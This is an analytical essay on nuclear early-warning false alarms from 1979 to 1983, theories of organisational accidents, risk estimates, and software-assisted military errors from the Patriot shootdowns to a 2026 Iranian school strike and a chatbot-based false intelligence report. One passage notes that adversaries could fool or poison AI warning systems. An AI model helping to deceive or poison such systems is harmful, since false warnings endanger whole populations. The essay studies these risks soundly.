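None of these command chains has launched nuclear weapons in war. The bombings of 1945 came before coded locks, missile crews and formal sole authority. Cold War crises show how leaders prepared their forces, but not whether a submarine captain, a Pakistani brigadier or the officers in the Perimeter bunker would fire after losing contact. Written rules are weakest as evidence for that situation, because they describe what a person may do, not what a frightened person with a working weapon would do.

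## False alarms in nuclear warning systems

False alarms give some evidence of how people in a nuclear command chain behave when they may be under attack. In November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, warning computers displayed missile attacks that were not happening, and duty officers had minutes to decide whether the warnings were real.

US officers assessed warning reports through telephone conferences. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate inquiry, describes three levels. A missile display conference connected the duty officers at four command posts. A threat assessment conference added senior commanders, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and triggered steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one. Between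 January 1979 and June 1980, the duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference.

The main safeguard was to compare data from two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while ground radars track the missile itself, so the same disturbance is unlikely to cause false readings in both. The US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to all four command posts.

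### November 1979: an exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A test scenario had entered NORAD's live warning computer. The fullest official account is Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo.

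The scenario was realistic enough that NORAD's staff didn't immediately recognise it as false. But satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches, and officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the discrepancy within a minute. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations convened a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The officers saw no need for the next step, a conference with Carter. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time NORAD took to rule out an attack at eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from when the test data appeared.

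Robert Gates, later US defence secretary, wrote that a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so six or eight minutes is a long time. Gates also told a story about the November alarm, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints. In his account, William Odom, a military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. But Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so Gates may have combined two events.

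At least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off before the conference finished, without the president on board. Brown assured Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft. But according to Forden, the crews who controlled the land-based missiles had received a preliminary warning of attack.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but after four months of tests NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators had been unable to replicate the exact failure and couldn't say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of money. After the alarms, the Air Force installed a separate $16 million test facility.

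### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, as the controller's instructions then required after any indication of attack.

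The screens cleared, but the false reports came back. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles six minutes after the first display, and the Pentagon's screen began to show an attack six minutes after that. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

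Officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The direct feeds from the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. But the threat assessment conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first display, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, and SAC stood down a minute later.

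The fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message to check the lines, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The chip was in the equipment that sent messages out after the computers had finished their analysis, so the NORAD officers responsible for judging whether an attack was real couldn't see the false numbers that others were asking about.

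Engineers then added a program to catch the error. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and succeeded. The new program didn't stop the false data, so SAC's screen showed about 2,000 missiles and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD eventually changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and gave its own officers a display of what they were sending out. New instructions required SAC's controllers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers.

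Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every stage. They were less confident that officers could respond in time if a real attack came just after stray data, while the officers were still looking for a fault. Brown shared this concern and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause officers to ignore a real alarm.

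### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The Soviet case is harder to reconstruct because there is no published inquiry like the American ones, and most of the details come from interviews with the officer on duty. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, one of the software specialists for a new system of early-warning satellites called Oko, was on duty at the bunker near Moscow that monitored it shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the Soviet Union had put Oko into service in late 1982 although it wasn't fully ready.

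Oko reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more, with its highest level of confidence. A siren sounded and a large red screen flashed the word "launch". According to RFE/RL, Petrov had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command. He instead reported a malfunction (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future*, 2019), although he put the odds of a real attack at about even.

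No independent sensor had ruled out an attack when the first alarm sounded. Ground radars would have detected incoming missiles only minutes later, as Physics Today notes, and they eventually showed nothing. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes the satellites' benefit as a few extra minutes for Soviet leaders to decide, and waiting for the radars would have used up much of that time. Petrov therefore relied on his expectation that the United States would start a war by attacking with everything it had, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system.

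Forden attributes the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds. Oko's satellites watched the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and reflections from clouds would be weaker. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised those reflections, possibly for the first time since the system began operating.

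The popular claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. He couldn't launch anything, and the officers who would have received his warning could also have waited for the radars. But a superior who received a high-confidence warning from the duty officer would have had less time than Petrov and more reason to believe it. Petrov's reasoning would also have failed against a different error. Forden points out that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, the alarm would have matched what Soviet officers expected of an American attack. The American test scenario of 1979 did look like a full attack, and only the sensors showed that there wasn't one.

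### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

These alarms became evidence in an argument about whether any organisation can run a dangerous technology safely for long. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways that designers didn't foresee, and tight coupling means that one event leads straight to the next, with little time or opportunity for anyone to step in.

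Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, noticed that aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres did dangerous work every day with remarkably few disasters. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, backup people and equipment, constant training, and a habit of learning from small errors. Their work became known as high reliability theory.

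Sagan tested the two theories against US nuclear history in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which covers the warning failures, the Cuban missile crisis and accidents involving bombers. He had expected high reliability theory to explain the good safety record, but concluded that normal accident theory explained the evidence better. According to the National Security Archive, he thought the false warnings pointed to deeper problems in the command system's design. Officials had blamed a chip or a person with the wrong tape, and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

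The June alarm fits Perrow's description closely. Nobody had foreseen that a line test could turn into an attack warning. The system was also tightly coupled. The Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. But under standing procedures, such a conference triggered protective measures, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

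The documents also support Sagan's point about learning. After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that new rules for the test computer had made a repeat impossible. This may have been true of that fault, but another part of the same system failed seven months later. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, traced wider trouble with the computers to fragmented management and to an order that NORAD use standard military machines that didn't meet its needs. At one point eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared the work, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. After the November alarm, a State Department message to allies also wrongly attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert that never happened.

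There is also evidence for the other side. Separate sensor feeds and trained officers exposed every one of these alarms as false. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, apparently because it had learned from the November 1979 alarm. GAO classed both failures as preventable, which would be surprising if complexity made such failures inevitable. But it accepted that no system could rule out every unusual case. In March 1980, for example, a Soviet submarine fired four missiles in training, and one briefly appeared to be on a path that could end in the United States.

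In *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), La Porte objected that Sagan had turned the Berkeley group's field studies into a theory the group had never proposed. The group had described how certain organisations achieved very low failure rates, but had not claimed that the same practices would prevent every accident or work everywhere. La Porte considered this research and normal accident theory complementary. Other critics complained that normal accident theory is hard to refute because it predicts that an accident will happen eventually but not when, so decades without one don't count against it.

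That complaint applies to both theories here, because each can explain an alarm that someone caught. Perrow's followers can treat it as a near-disaster and La Porte's as a safeguard that worked. The documents support the narrower finding that the people and the sensors performed well, while the organisation repeatedly failed to foresee how its own equipment and procedures would interact. The people's performance also depended on having a separate source to consult and, in Petrov's case, on the small size of the false attack.

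One way to choose between the theories is to ask how likely the faults were to combine. Sagan argued that the same false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* similarly argues that errors may one day coincide and lead officials to believe a false warning.

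Hart and Goldwater give a rate of about 98 detections a year that might threaten North America, and cite an estimate by NORAD's staff that a computer or communications fault produced false data two or three times a year. If each event lasted five minutes and they occurred independently, a fault would overlap with a possibly threatening detection roughly once in 200 years. Most overlaps would be harmless, because the two reports wouldn't match. But the estimate assumes that the events don't cluster. In a crisis, both sides would probably move forces and hold exercises, and officers would be quicker to see a connection between two reports.

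### What a record of caught alarms can show

The same incidents have reassured some people and worried others. Brown found the November alarm reassuring because people at every level had shown good judgement. A commentator at Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated" and says that no missile attack conference had ever taken place. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them was disturbing.

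Both readings have a selection problem, because the alarms available to study are all cases in which the checks worked. These cases show that the checks can work, but they can't be used to estimate how often the checks would fail.

A short record without failures rules out little. Four alarms reached a threat assessment conference in those 18 months, and none went further. With four trials, the exact formula gives a 95% upper limit of 53% on the chance that such an alarm would go further. No state has launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm in the nearly 48 years since the start of 1979. By the rule of three, used earlier for launch tests, the risk is therefore below about 6% a year with 95% confidence, if it stayed constant. That record is compatible with a yearly risk of one in a million, and also with one of 5%, which would probably mean a nuclear war within a generation.

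Even that limit may be too optimistic, because a large nuclear war might have left nobody to calculate it. Anyone able to do the calculation will find no such war in their past, whether the risk was high or low. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the absence of war as evidence of low risk, but it can't strengthen it.

The list of near misses is incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from its own equipment. The public did not learn of a six-second alarm on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Soviet records are far less complete. Counting known incidents therefore understates how often checks were needed to catch a false alarm. For the same number of failures, more unreported false alarms that were caught would mean the checks were more reliable, so gaps in the record are not necessarily evidence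 of greater danger.

*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a false alarm on 3 October 1979. One of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon, which led to a conference call at four in the morning. Under the rules, the duty officer at the Pentagon should have brought Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into the call. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

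The officer was right to depart from procedure and wait for a second radar. Petrov also departed from procedure four years later, and he too was right. In both cases, the written procedure would have sent a false warning to leaders, who would have had only the same uncertain data and less time. Two cases don't show that officers are usually right when they depart from procedure.

### Attempts to put a number on the risk

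In *Accidental Nuclear War: A Risk Assessment* (1986), Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott tried to estimate how likely it was that a false alarm during a crisis would outlast the time available for a decision. An alarm that officers resolve in two minutes does no harm if leaders have ten minutes to decide, but it could be disastrous if they have one. The researchers concluded that the danger was significant in a long crisis and would grow sharply as missiles based closer to their targets shortened the decision time.

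In a simplified calculation, halving the time available to decide makes it about sixteen times as likely that at least one alarm in a month-long crisis will still be unresolved at the deadline, even with no change in the sensors. The calculation assumes that about eight possible threats arrive each month, as in 1979–80, and that the time officers take to resolve each one follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. The chance that an alarm lasts longer than *T* minutes is then e^(−T). Over the month, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm is about 2% with six minutes to decide and about 33% with three.

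This result depends on the rare alarms that last. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explains that duty officers quickly dismissed most ambiguous events, but a few persisted long enough for SAC to alert its crews. If one alarm in a hundred is so confusing that extra minutes don't help, the monthly figure with six minutes to decide rises from 2% to almost 10%. Public records contain too few long alarms to show which assumption is better. An unresolved alarm also need not lead to war, because leaders might still choose to wait, and the simple model doesn't estimate how often they would.

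The 2013 fault-tree model by Barrett and colleagues includes the probability that a leader would launch after a convincing false alarm. Nobody has data on this probability because no leader has done so, and the model uses wide ranges for it. Historical incidents give some guidance on two other inputs, the frequency of US-Russian crises and the rate of serious false alarms on each side.

The ranges widen further when the model multiplies its inputs. If three factors are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the highest possible product is a thousand times the lowest. The model's estimates of the yearly chance of inadvertent war therefore vary more than a hundredfold, from a small fraction of 1% to several percent. A government can't use such a model to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The model is better for comparing remedies, because a measure that halves the rate of serious false alarms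 also halves the risk of war from such alarms, whatever the true figure is, as long as the measure doesn't change how leaders respond.

### Whether better AI would make warning more reliable

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, gives several reasons to expect AI to reduce false alarms. AI could work through satellite, radar and intelligence data fast enough in a crisis, when analysts may be unable to. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of past launches, or recognise the pattern of a failing sensor.

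Better classification would have helped with some of the historical false alarms more than others. It might have identified the falling rocket in October 1979. It would have helped less a month later, because the test scenario was designed to look like an attack, and a program given only those data would presumably have classified it as one. In June 1980 a faulty chip altered the messages after NORAD's analysis, so better analysis would not have prevented the alarm. A program that monitored the outgoing messages could have caught the error, but so could the ordinary error-checking code that NORAD later installed. Petrov's alarm is the hardest to judge. A modern image classifier might well distinguish sunlit cloud from a rocket plume, but perhaps not when the sun, satellite and clouds were aligned in a way that no one had recorded before.

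The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation observes that false alarms are more likely with any new system. In 1960, a recently built radar in Greenland registered echoes from the Moon as missiles, and Oko was about a year old when it reported sunlight as missile launches. An AI warning system would also make mistakes early on, and frequent software updates could introduce new ones.

Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to help process information and carry orders, and to give leaders more time in a crisis. But they warn that it can also cause automation bias and tighten the coupling that Perrow described. An enemy can also craft inputs that fool deep neural networks, or corrupt their training data. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk nuclear tasks without human control. AI has become far more capable since then, which weakens that argument. The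 risk of deception remains, though, because an enemy would have strong reasons to attack a warning system and could use advanced AI to do it.

A more accurate filter could raise the risk of accepting a false alarm by making the remaining alarms more believable. In an invented example, officers see 100 serious-looking false alarms a year and wrongly accept one in 100,000, so the expected number accepted is 0.001 a year. A program then removes 90 of the 100, and officers learn to trust the alarms that get through. If they now accept one in 5,000 of the remaining ten, the expected number doubles to 0.002. Officers have a sound reason to trust a filtered alarm more, because it is more likely to be real, but they could easily trust it too much.

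The other danger is that software will merge the sources that people used to compare. In June 1980 officers could see that NORAD's processed data disagreed with the direct feeds. If a program had combined the two into a single assessment, they might have seen only a high or low confidence score. The safer design uses AI to examine one stream of data, or to search for faults, and keeps at least one route from sensor to officer that doesn't pass through the same software. This design is somewhat slower and less accurate on ordinary days, so organisations are tempted to abandon it when nothing has gone wrong for years.

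Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that fear losing their weapons in a first strike to accept riskier automation, because they have more to gain from speed, while more confident governments can wait. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI in the United States are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although AI has made some progress in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step and say that much work remains. The agreement concerns the decision to use a weapon, so a government could keep it while letting software filter the warnings its leaders see.

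## Investigations of conventional forces that relied on software

The nuclear false alarms did not lead to a launch because officers had a separate sensor to check a suspect display against and a few minutes to do so. Crews in conventional wars have sometimes had neither, and people have died as a result. Inquiries and leaks about these cases show who formally made the decision and what the software had already determined by then.

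### Patriot crews in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main long-range air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer uses their speed, height and path to classify each one as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must approve every shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria for a hostile missile unless the crew intervenes. Automatic mode exists because a salvo of ballistic missiles could arrive faster than people can respond. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

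The first aircraft that a Patriot crew fired on was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. The crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry later traced the error to the computer's criteria, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and also matched a jet coming in to land. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

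The crew formally made that decision and could have held fire, but the software's label determined which rule of engagement they applied. They would normally have needed more evidence or permission from above to fire on an unidentified aircraft, but they could fire at once in self-defence on a missile heading for their own radar. They had little to check the label against. Their battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so they could reach their battalion only through another battery's radio. Their training had covered generic threats, not the weapons Iraq had or how to recognise a false alarm.

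A day later, the warning equipment in an American F-16 showed that a radar was tracking the aircraft. The pilot fired a missile at the source, which was a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt.

It isn't clear that anyone on the ground decided to fire in the second shootdown, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that a person would have to ready them before any shot. On 2 April the computers showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because several radars were close enough together to interfere with one another. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, and the missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

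The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in 2005. The board credited Patriot with successfully engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it fired at. It also found that the electronic query system had performed badly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence units shared too little of what they saw. Its third criticism was that Patriot ran largely automatically and crews had learned to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but there were few missiles over Iraq and a great many friendly aircraft. The board wanted to give crews more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

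John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot in its early years, examined the same incidents at the Army's request. He concluded that designers had automated whatever they could without working out what this left the crew to do. The Army then trained crews in routine drills, which taught them the steps of an engagement but not how to judge whether the computer was right. Tests long before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army had not adequately fixed this in the software or prepared crews for it.

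In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argues that people are bad at watching a mostly reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds. If so, the board's call for more operator control is only a partial remedy. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could already refuse to fire, but they had no way to find out, in a minute and from one screen, whether they should. If the label had been correct, they could have lost the radar and perhaps their lives by holding fire.

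### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found from the recorded data that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The airliner was climbing and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code that he had probably picked up from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left.

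Rogers authorised the shot about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The crew was in a gunfight with Iranian boats at the time, expected an air attack, and got no answer to its radio warnings. Fogarty thought stress and this expectation had led the crew to distort what it read. The commander of the Sides, a nearby frigate, had much the same information and judged that the aircraft was no threat.

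The decision to shoot down the airliner in 1988 was a human one in nearly every sense, and the software had the facts right, but the display played a part. The large screens didn't show altitude, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read numbers from a small panel and compare them over time during a battle. A simple arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have prevented the shootdown.

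The two cases call for opposite corrections. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed the computer's incorrect label, while the Vincennes's crew overlooked the correct altitude on its own system. Telling crews in general to trust the computer less might have helped the Patriot crew, but it would have been useless or worse on the Vincennes.

Neither reform would fully prevent errors in fast engagements. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, defending a carrier group in the Red Sea against missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement, fired at two American F/A-18s within about a minute, hitting one and missing the other. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. A legal officer in the strike group gave the first clear warning outside the cruiser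 after noticing friendly "blue tracks" on a contact that others had taken for an anti-ship missile.

Someone then asked the ship over the radio to stop shooting. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the Navy's finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. This looks more like human error than a software fault, though the network evidently held a correct identification that didn't reach the right person in time. The cruiser had already fired both missiles by the time someone noticed the problem, which also shows that a right to intervene is of little use when there is only a minute or two to exercise it.

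### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. Other accounts estimate that 120 children were killed, or more than 150 people in total. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since some count only children.

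The error was years old and did not arise in an engagement lasting seconds. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, dates the wall separating the two to between 2013 and 2016. The US military had classified the building as part of the naval facility and never changed the entry.

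The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit agency had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

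The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Its age is probably only part of the explanation, because images from about 2019 would have been taken after the wall went up and should have shown a building cut off from the base. Either nobody looked at the images closely, or whoever did already believed the database.

Under US doctrine, a commander formally decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. An optional step, target vetting, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone did it. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did review its targets before the war.

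Officials told CNN that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. If the officials are right, better software for spotting old data might not have prevented the strike, because commanders could have ignored its warnings too.

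The part AI played is disputed. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside it, suggested roughly that many. The school was hit that day. But a planner working by hand from the same database would have found the same site listed as a military facility. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the AI systems had largely done what their developers programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

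Planners can prepare an opening strike for weeks or months, so they may have had quite a long time to review each of the first day's thousand targets, even though a thousand in a day is one every 86 seconds. Haste on the day is therefore a weak explanation for an error that had been in a database since at least 2019. The pressure must have grown afterwards, because O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 targets after a month, or more than 400 a day, and staff can't have prepared all of those in peacetime.

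The software probably contributed more by passing on an old judgement about the school very quickly than by producing a new, wrong one. An entry that a person made years ago looks the same on a screen as one made yesterday, unless the program shows how old each entry is. Kamien's hypothetical about a school that a database still lists as a military building describes almost exactly this error.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a Bloomberg report from September that Palantir had upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, which suggests that the earlier version could recommend one without doing so. The Decoder also mentions targeting experts who want targets compared automatically with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. The map comparison is probably the more useful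 check, because the maps don't share the old database's errors, whereas a program that re-reads the same stale records will tend to confirm them.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, which began in March under a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted findings in April, but in July a defence official told CNN that the investigation was still going on because the mistakes went back years. CNN's sources said that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews, even though officers still launching strikes on Iran could have used them. As of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. One source said this was because the review couldn't run alongside the independent investigation.

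### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN disclosed the episode in September, citing four anonymous sources (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces passages in which two of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship sailed on.

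The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives the fullest account of the error. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public material and produced the false conclusion. The analyst didn't notice the mistake, used AI again to format the report, and sent the report up the chain of command.

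CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. No public account identifies the chatbot, gives the wording of the question or explains what made officials look again. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the special operations command with catching the error, but in CNN's original account the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the mistake. Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

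Commanders held all the formal authority to board the ship, but the whole operation was based on the chatbot's assessment. The commanders didn't catch the error because they were deciding what to do about a ship they believed had nuclear components on board. The report looked like any other, so they had no particular reason to question whether the components existed.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher at Stanford and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but the facts would also fit an analyst who was rushed or careless, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

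The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source. An armed boarding would have caused a serious dispute with China, but states have had similar disputes without going to war. In 1993, with no chatbot involved, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. The ship was stranded for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients.

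The weakness is unlikely to be confined to one analyst. Greenbaum (2026), in *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'*, writes that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no common standard for verifying their output. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. Three senior senators then demanded investigations (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026).

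### Lavender

The best-known claims about military decision support concern Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its output, although they knew that about 10% of the people it marked were marked in error.

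The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Lavender could be partly both, because a database becomes a target list in practice if the people who consult it stop checking its entries. A written requirement to examine each target doesn't show how long analysts spent doing so.

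### The case for decision support

Supporters of these systems point out that no staff can watch all the video that modern sensors collect. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reports that with about 20 people, a US Army corps using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. But a staff of 20 is less likely to include someone who remembers that a building became a school.

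Software can also detect things that people miss. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes the 2019 raid in Barisha, Syria, on the leader of Islamic State. Most surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. He lost an arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is correct, Maven detected a real vehicle that was then misidentified.

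The strongest argument for decision support is that people make the same errors without it. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to protect such sites still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. The case closely resembles Minab, and a program that compared target lists with a current street map might have prevented both.

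Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. That shortage makes software look attractive, but it also leaves fewer people able to check the software.

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), by Probasco, Helen Toner and two colleagues, supports such systems within limits and asks commanders to consider whether a system's scope is clear, whether its data suit the situation, and how people will interact with it. Minab was mainly a failure of data, and the ship mainly a failure in how people interacted with the system. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, raises a different doubt with O'Connor. He argues that targeting systems maximise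 the number of possible strikes and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

### Errors per decision

These investigations cannot establish how often decisions made with software go wrong, or whether they do so more often than decisions made without it. Inquiries usually begin with a disaster, so they mostly cover failures. They also miss most failures to act, because there is no wreckage to investigate when software doesn't show anyone a genuine target.

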